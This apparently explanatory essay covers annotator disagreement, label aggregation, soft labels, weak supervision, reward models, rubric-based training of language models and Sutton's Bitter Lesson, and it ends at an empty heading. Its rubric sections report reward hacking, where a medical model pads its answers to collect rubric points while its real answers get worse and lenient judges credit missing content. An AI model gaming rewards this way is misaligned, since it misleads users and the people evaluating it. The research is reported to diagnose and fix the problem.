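*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve annotators who made errors independently, two of whom were usually wrong. When three of the twelve labeled each item, the Dawid–Skene method found the right label 88.2% of the time, compared with 81.2% for majority vote. This advantage shrank to about three percentage points when mediocre annotators replaced the two bad ones.

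### Errors that experts share

Now suppose the two novices had the same teacher and always give the same answer. Each is still right 60% of the time and still agrees with the specialist 58% of the time, but the formula now estimates the specialist's accuracy at 58% and the novices' at 100%. The method would follow the novices on every scan, including the one above.

Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, describe a more extreme case with ten sources of labels. Five are independent and 99% accurate, and the other five all repeat the same random guess for each item. A method that assumes all ten are independent rates the guessing sources as 100% accurate and the good ones as 50%. Even with the correct accuracies, a method can pick the wrong label if it counts two related opinions as separate evidence, as a worked example in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via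 Ising Models* (2026) shows.

A statistician can look for annotators who agree suspiciously often, but this only works if the other annotators don't make the same error. If a whole profession learned to read a harmless mark as disease, its members would agree and their votes wouldn't reveal the error. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) notes that comparing annotators reveals their biases relative to each other but not the bias they share. If three doctors rate the same patients' pain at 5, 6 and 7 on average, the third gives higher ratings than the first, but the true average could be 5, 7 or 9.

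Shared errors also limit what a project gains by hiring more annotators. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, then n annotators provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language models that judged other models' answers, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than five. The errors were more closely related among the most accurate models, including models from different companies.

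The remedy for errors that experts share is evidence from outside the group. According to a National Institutes of Health summary, the statisticians Paul Albert and Lori Dodd found that researchers can hardly ever tell from voting data which assumption about shared errors is correct, even though the estimated error rates depend on it. Verifying even a small percentage of cases with a definitive test made the estimates insensitive to that assumption. For macular oedema, Krause and colleagues suggest a different kind of scan, optical coherence tomography, because ordinary photographs show the condition only indirectly.

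### Experts and crowds

Experts are scarce, so many projects hire crowd workers, members of the public who do small tasks online. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known early comparison of crowd workers with experts. One of its five tasks was to rate the emotions in news headlines. On average, the combined ratings of four workers matched the experts' views as well as one expert's ratings did, but the number needed varied by emotion. Two workers were enough for anger, surprise required nine, and ten were too few for fear.

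In another task, workers decided which kind of president a sentence referred to. The workers' majority answer differed from the expert label on only one of 177 sentences. The expert label was wrong in that case, because it classified the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

Emotion-rating programs also did better on five of the seven scales when trained on one set of crowd ratings than when trained on one expert's ratings. Snow and colleagues suggest that this was because a set of crowd ratings mixes several people's biases, while an expert's ratings all share the same bias. However, any fluent reader could attempt these tasks, and although voting cancels scattered mistakes, it can't supply knowledge that all the voters lack.

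When labels record preferences, there may be no correct answer to check experts or crowd workers against. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed and the two crowd workers agreed. Even in these, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. For the full dataset, the figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how ties are broken.

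Expertise may not explain this, because Jha found nearly the same rate of disagreement between two groups of experts. On another dataset, MT-Bench, its creators and the experts they had recruited chose opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparisons. The sample is small and the tasks differ, but the result suggests that any two groups of annotators might disagree at about this rate.

The six models ranked in the same order whichever group's labels Jha used, partly because many of the disagreements cancelled out in the averages and partly by luck. Changing the group typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and one pair of models was only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates a 28% chance that at least one of six models would change place, and an 86% chance with ten models spread over the same range.

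Averages don't help when a system learns from each label separately, as reward models do (see the next section), or when a project validates language-model judges against human labels. Jha tested three judges, and all agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A different scoring method gave smaller gaps, two of which could have been due to chance. Jha doesn't know the cause but suggests that the judges may have been trained on crowd workers' preferences. Whatever the cause, how well a judge agrees with humans depends on which humans the project hired.

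### Mistakes, ambiguity and differences of view

The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) use ideas from survey research to distinguish four causes. The examples in the table are invented.

| Cause | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult item | A blurred photograph that puzzles everyone | Clearer instructions, trying out hard cases in advance |
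| Annotator's habit | A doctor who regularly misses small bleeds | Screening, training, practice rounds |
| Momentary slip | A tired doctor who would answer differently tomorrow | Shorter sessions, shuffled order |
| Difference of view | Two doctors who draw the line for "severe" in different places | An agreed standard, or separate labels for each view |

A single round of labels can't separate these causes. Detecting a slip requires the same person to judge the same item again, and you can't tell a difference of view from a mistake without asking for reasons. Chew and colleagues used a dataset with both kinds of information. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs and explained their answers. Two months later, they judged whether each answer and explanation, including their own, made sense, without knowing who had written them.

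The annotators approved about 90% of the answers in a typical case. The researchers estimated how much approval varied with each factor, as a standard deviation on the log-odds scale: 1.08 for the person judging, 0.97 for the item and 0.48 for particular pairings of judge and author. They conclude that individual differences describe this task better than a single truth does.

The evidence for real differences of view is too weak to fully support that conclusion. The largest figure shows that some people were stricter judges, which could be a habit. The figure for pairings is the best sign that certain people saw the sentences in the same way, but it is the smallest of the three and is based on four annotators. Chew and colleagues also warn that two people may agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training, so this method can't rule out shared errors either.

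A stronger clue came from the ambiguous items, where the annotators accepted more than one label. Two months later, people were less likely to reject their own answers to these items than their answers to the others. If the disagreements had come from confusion or carelessness, we would expect people to have rejected these answers more often.

### One standard or many views

Project leaders can influence how much annotators disagree. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive instructions, which ask everyone to apply one standard, from descriptive instructions, which ask for each person's own view. They had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, in three groups of 20:

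| Instructions | Average agreement, % | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9 | 0.20 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7 | 0.78 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 72.5 | 0.15 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The first group's 73.9% gives a kappa of only 0.20 because people who labelled at random, in the same proportions, would have agreed about 67% of the time. The third group agreed no more than the first. People given a short definition evidently applied their own views, even though they were asked about criteria.

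A company that moderates posts under a written policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who studies what people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argue that many datasets fall in between and serve neither purpose well. Descriptive labels also need far more annotators, since three or four people can't represent a population.

High agreement under detailed guidelines shows that the annotators followed them, not that the guidelines are right. If the guidelines contain a mistake, every annotator who follows them will repeat it. But outsiders can read and challenge written guidelines, which is much harder to do with assumptions that experts absorbed during their training.

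A project that wants to keep the range of opinion can train on soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer. If seven of ten people call a post hateful, its soft label is 0.7, and the loss for a predicted probability p is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

This loss is lowest at p = 0.7. With a majority label, the loss is −log p, which pushes p towards 1 as if everyone had agreed. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) points out that drawing one label at random from the votes in each round of training has the same effect on average as training on soft labels, so the method also works with software that accepts only one label per example.

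In *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), models trained on soft labels reproduced the spread of human answers to contested examples, while models trained on single labels settled on one answer. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that soft labels also improved accuracy on a dataset of ambiguous images, by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points on top of the gain from correcting the majority labels.

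A soft label of 0.7 from ten annotators doesn't show whether the three who disagreed were careless or had a good reason. Soft labels are also unreliable when there are few annotators. If opinion in the population is split 70 to 30, three randomly chosen people will be unanimous 37% of the time, and the label will show no disagreement. If researchers keep each person's answers and record who gave them, they can return to these questions later. Jha could not use two of four preference datasets because one had only a single annotator per conversation and the other had discarded the annotators' identities.

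### Writing rules instead of labels

Experts can also label data without looking at every example. In weak supervision, they write rough rules as short programs, and a computer applies the rules to the whole dataset. Ratner and colleagues built a system called Snorkel for this. One of their tasks was to find statements that a chemical causes a disease. A typical rule checks for the word "causes" between the chemical and the disease. If the word is there, the rule labels the example "yes" when the chemical comes first and "no" when the disease does. Otherwise it gives no label. Another rule looks the pair up in a database.

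Snorkel estimates the rules' accuracies from their agreements and disagreements, much as Dawid and Skene did for people, and combines the rules' outputs into soft labels. A neural network then trains on those labels and can learn to recognize cases the rules miss. For example, none of the 33 rules labeled a sentence linking magnesium to the muscle disease myasthenia gravis, but the network classified it correctly.

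On this task, the network had an F1 score of 45.3, compared with 47.3 for one trained on hand-labelled data. For chest X-rays, radiologists helped write rules that assigned labels based on the written reports. A network trained on those labels had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.76 for one trained on hand labels.

In a user study, biomedical researchers spent a day learning Snorkel and writing rules to find married couples in news articles. Networks trained with their rules averaged an F1 score of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for networks trained on seven hours of hand labelling. Individual scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7, so the results depended heavily on who wrote the rules. The hand labels came from crowd workers, so the study doesn't show what the researchers would have achieved by labelling articles themselves for a day.

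People who write rules for the same task tend to repeat each other, so some of the votes are effectively copies. Snorkel searches for rules that agree too often and adjusts for the overlap. When Ratner and colleagues pooled all 125 rules from the user study, this adjustment raised the F1 score of the combined votes to 56.6, above the 50.0 of the best individual's rules. The adjustment can't correct a misconception that all the rule writers share.

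The case for weighting rules by their estimated accuracy is also less settled than Snorkel's results suggest. Ratner and colleagues found that this weighting improved the final network by 0.5 to 5.5 points over a plain average on six tasks. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used majority votes instead, because an earlier benchmark had found them among the most consistent methods, and two methods more elaborate than majority voting did not reliably do better.

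Zhu and others found that 50 hand labels were enough for a project to do without rules on many standard tests. Zhang and colleagues later found that fewer than 200 were enough on four of six older tests, but these tests had few categories. Sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories took more than 1,000 hand labels.

For one task, a graduate law student on the team studied only 24 labelled examples before writing rules to spot unfair terms in online contracts. A network trained first on the rules' labels and then on the available hand labels scored about five points higher than one trained on the hand labels alone.

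## Expert preferences and rubrics in the training of language models

When a parent asks a chatbot about a baby's fever, many different answers would be good, so there is no single label for training to reproduce. Developers often use reinforcement learning instead. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. Experts can shape this score, called the reward, by choosing between answers, listing what a good answer must contain, or helping to write general principles.

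Companies now buy expert judgement on a large scale. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), the start-up Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day for work it sells to AI companies as training data.

### Learning a reward from choices

Doctors may find it hard to give an answer a score out of 100, but they can usually say which of two answers they would rather a patient received. A reward model is a network that learns from such choices to give any answer a score, r. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that an expert prefers answer A to answer B with probability

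P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training minimizes −log P for the experts' choices. Suppose the reward model initially gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 1.0, but a doctor prefers A. The formula gives the doctor's choice a probability of only 38%, so the loss is 0.97. The loss falls as A's score rises and as B's drops, in each case at a rate of 1 − P, or 0.62. Moving both scores by that amount gives 1.12 and 0.38, which raises the probability of the doctor's choice to 68%. The network uses the same weights for every answer, so the scores of similar answers change too. The model can then score millions of answers that no doctor has read.

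If seven doctors in ten prefer A, the best-fitting difference between the scores is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Like a soft label, this number doesn't show why they prefer it. If the better answers also tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to reward length. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) list length, formatting and annotators' biases among the superficial features that reward models tend to pick up.

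### Scoring answers with a rubric

A rubric makes the reasons explicit. An expert lists criteria and gives each one a weight, which is negative for things the answer should avoid. A second language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not. The reward is

reward = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Results below 0 count as 0.

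Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C. An invented rubric might have four criteria:

- Tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby at once: +5
- Asks about warning signs, such as trouble feeding: +3
- Explains how to take the temperature accurately: +2
- Recommends ibuprofen, which is unsuitable at this age: −4

The positive weights add up to 10, so four possible answers would score as follows:

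| Answer | Criteria that apply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | See a doctor, warning signs | 0.8 |
| B | See a doctor | 0.5 |
| C | Warning signs, temperature | 0.5 |
| D | See a doctor, warning signs, ibuprofen | 0.4 |

The average reward is 0.55, so training makes A more likely and the other three less likely. Recommending ibuprofen halves D's reward. B and C tie, although C leaves out the most important advice.

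A doctor who disagrees with one of these rewards can find the criterion responsible and dispute its wording or weight. Some developers instead show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single score. This worked best overall in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, but each criterion's effect on the score is harder to identify.

### Principles written in prose

Experts and developers can also state preferences as general principles. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticized and rewrote its own answers according to a short list of principles. A model then used the principles to choose the better answer in each pair, and these choices were used to train a reward model. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace rubric-based rewards to this method, which applied the same principles to every task.

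The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models is much longer than its predecessor and gives more space to reasons than to rules. Claude uses it to produce training data, including example conversations, and to rank possible answers. Anthropic wrote the document and asked outside experts for feedback.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. In a related method called deliberative alignment, OpenAI trains models on the text of its safety policies, and a judge with access to those policies scores the answers. Before OpenAI added principles for teenage users to the Model Spec in December 2025, it showed them to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association.

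In both cases, outside experts commented on a text that the company controlled. They also influence any particular answer less directly than they would through a rubric. A principle about caring for users' wellbeing applies to the parent of the feverish baby, but the model has to infer from it that the parent should take the baby to a doctor.

### Do experts have to write the criteria?

Much of the evidence on this question comes from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025. It has 5,000 medical conversations, each with its own rubric, and the rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria in total. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians contributed to the test over 11 months. A language model, GPT-4.1, applies the criteria. In five of the test's seven themes, it agreed with physicians' judgements at least as well as the average physician did.

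Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on about 3,500 of these conversations and tested it on 1,000 others, using the physicians' criteria:

| Training signal | Score, % |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| A judge's overall score | 23.9 |
| A judge's overall score, given a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0 |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8 |
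| Rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9 |

The model's rubrics were as good as the physicians' when it had a reference answer, and worse when it didn't. Experts may therefore be able to supply good answers and leave the criteria to a model. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) similarly found that when judges had the official answer to a question, removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference to their grades.

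A reference answer can also pass on a mistake. One of Gunjal and colleagues' questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The reference answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents over four hours, and stating that dose has one of the highest weights in the rubric. If the dose were wrong, training would reward the model for repeating it.

Models do much worse at writing rubrics without such help. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers and asked model judges to pick the better answer in each pair. Two people wrote a rubric for each question without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their versions. Judges that used these rubrics were more accurate than judges that wrote their own, with a gap of 27%. The researchers selected difficult cases, including many in which the worse answer was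 longer or looked more polished, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary questions.

To reuse experts' work, Yang and colleagues grouped similar criteria from HealthBench and condensed them into 29 general ones, such as not inventing clinical information. Two experts checked 500 of the assignments to groups and agreed with 95%. For each conversation, a language model picks out the relevant criteria, 11.5 on average. A model trained this way scored 0.345 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as one trained on the physicians' rubrics for each conversation. A model trained on rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question scored 0.321.

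The two experts needed only a few weeks, but they built on the work of HealthBench's 262 physicians. Condensing criteria can also remove the conditions that made them true. One of the 29 criteria is that the answer should provide a combination therapy. That is right for some diseases, but would reward needless drugs if the selecting model applied it to the wrong patient. The score depended heavily on selection, falling from 0.345 to 0.051 when the researchers used all 29 criteria for every conversation.

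In *ConRub-Med* (2026), by Zhu, Xia and colleagues, experts had an even smaller role. Three language models from different companies each proposed 20 to 30 criteria per question, using a reference answer where one was available. A fourth model removed errors and kept only criteria that all three had proposed. Two medical experts then rated criteria for 17 questions without knowing the source of each criterion. Both considered 99.3% of the agreed criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model.

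The agreed criteria also gave better results in training. On HealthBench-Hard, a harder part of the test, the untrained model scored 6.3. Training with one model's criteria raised the score to between 23.6 and 26.0, and training with the agreed criteria raised it to 32.7. But the model's accuracy on a general instruction-following test fell from 87% to 45%. A later addition to the method partly fixed this problem. Each figure comes from a single training run.

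Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the three models may make the same error, and that requiring all three to agree can discard a useful criterion that only one of them generated.

These studies suggest that experts don't have to write every criterion used in training, at least in medicine. Good reference answers or an existing set of expert criteria can replace much of that writing. But all three training studies relied on physicians' criteria to test whether these substitutes worked, so a developer in a field with no equivalent of HealthBench would still need experts to write a test.

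### Higher scores, worse answers

A model can learn to collect points without giving better answers, which is a form of reward hacking. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small model trained on medical rubrics with a weighted sum like the one above. Its score on HealthBench's rubrics for individual conversations rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria that the researchers had kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria measure whether an answer gets the main decision right for the particular patient.

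The trained model's answers were four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in a long text.

The researchers blame the weighted sum, in which easy criteria can make up for a missed decision, as they do for answer C in the invented example. To test this, they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, no more than the effect of rewording an answer.

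Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer satisfies everything in it. In the fever example, the first group could require sending the baby to a doctor and not recommending ibuprofen, with a weight of 5 + 4 = 9. The second could require asking about warning signs and explaining how to take a temperature, with a weight of 3 + 2 = 5. Answer B scores 9/14, or 0.64, and answer C scores 5/14, or 0.36, so they no longer tie. ProRubric also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care.

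With ProRubric, the score on the separate criteria was 36.8 instead of 26.0. This is still far below the untrained model's 54.1, because a model can still gain points in one group to make up for points lost in another. Asking the judge for one overall score based on the original criteria gave nearly the same score, 36.7. Simply making the answers 42% shorter hardly helped, giving 27.1.

A model trained to imitate example answers, without reinforcement learning, scored 66.3, higher than any of the rubric methods, but its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell by five points. Imitation had come last in Gunjal and colleagues' comparison, perhaps because their example answers were less suitable.

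Mahmoud and colleagues had already noticed that rubric training can make answers worse, but gave a different explanation. They compared a medical model trained on rubrics with the original model. Judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, while judges without rubrics preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

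In the rubrics they analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. An expert can list the facts an answer should include, but listing every way it could be misleading or bloated is much harder. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the penalties from their model-written rubrics made no difference to the final score, and suggested that models are poor at predicting which mistakes to penalize.

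Both explanations may be partly right. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, so the way points are added matters, but most of the loss remained. Rubric training doesn't always do damage, since it improved creative writing in the same study. Yang and colleagues' medical model wrote shorter answers after training, with an average of 364 tokens (words or parts of words), down from 683. One of their 29 criteria is that answers shouldn't be long or redundant.

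### Credit for content that isn't there

Even a good rubric fails if the judge misapplies it. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, describe a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether this depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only mentions that guidelines differ by region, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

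To see how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for some criterion and deleted everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the answers it had credited before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When they deleted only generic statements, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%, so deleting the required content made surprisingly little difference.

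One such error can reverse the effect of training on an answer. Suppose answer B in the fever example mentions that warning signs exist but doesn't ask about them, and the judge gives it the three points anyway. Its reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the average of the four answers rises from 0.55 to 0.625. B's reward is now above average, so training makes B more likely instead of less.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how these errors build up. At regular points in training, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the judge had just started to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge of medical answers, the share that all three rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was giving full credit to an answer that met only one of several requirements in a criterion. Experts can make this error less likely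 by writing one requirement per criterion.

These findings also cast some doubt on the scores reported in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and the main evaluation. Some of the improvement may have come from the model learning to produce responses that this judge scores highly.

Using a stronger judge is the simplest remedy, but it costs more. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would have been to write them without it. When this likelihood stops rising, the model has stopped learning the rubric's criteria. In all their runs, this point came within 100 training steps of the best score from the stronger judges. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end of training, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

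Fan and Yoon's remedy has the judge give three scores for each criterion, of which only the lowest is used: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The method also rewrites unclear criteria during training and gives more weight to those the model keeps failing. Compared with ordinary rubric training, it improved accuracy on questions about medical research by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points and scores on HealthBench-Hard by 2.5 to 3.2 points.

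They ran each experiment only once, and a different training algorithm did slightly better than their method in one of the three HealthBench-Hard comparisons. Training a new model on the final, rewritten rubric recovered only 5% of the gain on that test. The benefit seems to come from adjusting the rubric to the model's current mistakes, so experts can't simply improve a rubric once and reuse it.

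Zhu and colleagues instead changed the marking scheme so that the judge gives +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. A model can no longer gain by guessing at everything the rubric might ask for. The change raised the HealthBench-Hard score from 32.7 to 36.4. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out criteria at random during training to make the reward harder to exploit.

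### Knowledge that never reaches the rubric

Experts may leave out a criterion because it seems too obvious to mention or they don't realize they use it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) notes that experts in creative fields often agree about quality without being able to state shared criteria. It also cites research showing that people who make predictions for a living have little insight into which cues they use, and that unstated cues can outweigh the stated ones.

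Some of this knowledge is easy to write down once someone thinks of it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user requests a walking tour for elderly people, and the response should include rest breaks and accessible routes even though the request doesn't mention them. Other criteria only make sense to people with the right background. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) found that AI judges systematically disagreed with human experts on criteria that assumed a native speaker's knowledge. It recommends writing that knowledge into the criterion.

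Researchers have proposed several ways to draw out what experts leave unsaid. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), interviewers show senior practitioners specific AI answers and ask which details they noticed and what would have changed their minds. The interviewers then compare several experts' reasoning, so that one person's views don't become the standard.

Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, start from the comments that experts write in the margins of drafts. A language model infers a rubric from the comments, uses it to predict what the experts would say about a draft, and revises the rubric where the predictions are wrong. The predictions directly test whether the rubric has captured the experts' habits, though the rubric would capture their bad habits too.

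*Rubricon* (2026) looks for gaps in a rubric by having a model write an answer that satisfies it. A reviewer lists what the answer is missing, and the model turns the valid omissions into new criteria. The instructions warn against adding criteria for steps that matter only in one way of solving the problem, since these would penalize correct answers that take a different approach.

Pairwise choices avoid some of this difficulty, because experts can act on a preference that they can't explain. Zhu and colleagues combine pairwise choices with rubrics. When all eight of a model's answers to a question get the same rubric score, a second language model judges them in pairs, and training uses a preference only if it stays the same when the judge sees the answers in the opposite order. This raised the HealthBench-Hard score from 36.4 to 39.0 and accuracy on the instruction-following test from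 44% to 75%. Only 120 preferences passed the check, and there was only one training run, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from them. The researchers have not yet tested whether clinicians would make the same choices as the judge.

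## Does built-in knowledge still pay as data and computing power grow?

A hospital that spends a year collecting rules, concepts or rubrics from its doctors risks having a larger model with more data soon make that work unnecessary. This has happened to AI researchers before, and *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that in the long run it always does.

### Sutton's argument

The argument starts from the falling price of computation. Researchers usually plan a project as if their computing power were fixed, in which case human knowledge is one of the few things that can improve a program. But not long after a typical project ends, far more computing power becomes available. Sutton sees the same four steps in several fields:

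1. Researchers build what they know into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even holds it back.
4. A breakthrough comes from an opposing approach, which puts more computation into search and learning.

In chess, for example, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of moves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge.

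The third step, that built-in knowledge does harm, matters most to anybody deciding whether to involve experts. If the knowledge merely stopped mattering, it would still be worth having in the meantime. Sutton gives two reasons for the harm: building in knowledge takes time away from general methods, and it complicates programs in ways that make them less able to use extra computation. Sutton concedes that knowledge and computation needn't conflict, but says they tend to in practice.

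Sutton's essay is a history of fields where general methods won, so it can't show how often they lose. It also allows for some built-in knowledge. Sutton warns against building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries, but notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which builds in a symmetry under shifts.

### Go without human games

The game of Go supplied strong evidence for Sutton's view. The first versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned from thousands of human games before they played against themselves. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a successor that skipped the human games and began with random moves. A neural network guided a search for good moves, then learned to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of the game. The improved network guided the next round of games. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games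 to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

That score doesn't isolate the effect of the human games, because the team also merged two networks into one, removed some hand-designed input features and stopped using fast random games to evaluate positions. The team's paper in *Nature*, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, makes a fairer comparison between the self-taught player and a network of the same design trained on human moves. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

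AlphaGo Zero still depended on people for the rules of Go. The rules let it play millions of games and know exactly who won each one. A hospital has no comparable way to generate cases and learn their exact outcomes.

### How much Go knowledge was still worth

Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, put some built-in knowledge back. Wu's program, KataGo, also started from random play and used no human games. It trained for 19 days on up to 28 graphics processors and overtook ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that had used 2,000 of them for about two weeks. KataGo used 1.4 processor-years and ELF OpenGo used 74, about fifty times as much.

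To find out where the saving came from, Wu removed one component at a time in runs of about two days. The table shows how much longer training took to reach the same strength without each one.

| Component removed | Specific to Go? | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | Yes | × 1.65 |
| Extra input features and endgame shortcuts | Yes | × 1.55 |
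| Layers that combine information from the whole board | No | × 1.60 |
| Mixing quick searches with full ones | No | × 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | × 1.30 |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then excluding the bad ones from training | No | × 1.25 |

If these effects multiply, the two Go-specific components reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 2.6 and the four general ones by about 3.6, or 9.1 together. Wu suspects that the total is higher, since several components were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. Some of the remaining difference from ELF probably comes from engineering. Knowledge of Go therefore explains only a modest part of the fiftyfold saving. If the price of computation halved every two years, waiting less than three years would cut the cost by the same factor of 2.6.

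This fits Sutton's second step but shows no sign of the third. Predicting the score and the owner of each point was still helping at the end of the short runs, when KataGo played about as well as a human professional. Wu argues that this helps because a win or loss alone doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged. If the network also has to predict who will own each point, its error is large in the part it misjudged. This knowledge comes from the way Go is scored and contains no advice about how to play. Some of the input features, such as one that marks stones an opponent can capture with a well-known tactic, are closer to what Sutton criticizes.

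### Proteins: structure that moved into the data

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts that shape with an architecture that builds in specialist knowledge. It compares the protein with related ones, keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and repeatedly adjusts the table to make the entries for each group of three amino acids consistent. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, keeps the table and these adjustments but has less built-in geometry. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaFold 3's developers found no benefit from building in rotational symmetry and trained the model on rotated copies of the data instead.

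*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) removed those as well. Its model consists of standard transformer blocks, the general-purpose design behind most language models, and also learns about rotations from rotated copies. The table gives average TM-scores, which measure how well the predicted overall shape matches the real one, with 1 for a perfect match. ESMFold is an intermediate case because it uses a language model trained on protein sequences instead of the comparison with related proteins, but keeps the table of pairs.

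| Model | CAMEO22 (183 proteins) | CASP14 (70 harder proteins) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 0.803 | 0.611 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 0.837 | 0.720 |

The largest SimpleFold comes close to AlphaFold 2 on the easier test but is well behind on the harder one. Larger versions do better, especially on the harder proteins, as Sutton would expect.

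SimpleFold's training data weaken its support for the bitter lesson. Only about 160,000 of the largest model's training structures came from experiments. Almost nine million others, or 98% of the total, came from databases of predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. Much of what the designers of those models built into the architecture could therefore reach SimpleFold through its labels. The result shows that a general network can do without the specialist architecture when it trains on millions of that architecture's predictions, but not that it could have done so before those predictions existed.

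SimpleFold itself also retains some specialist knowledge. It takes its description of each sequence from a protein language model, and it gets the typical local shape of each amino acid from software that uses rules from chemistry. Its loss has an extra term for the distances between nearby atoms.

### Does the advantage shrink with scale?

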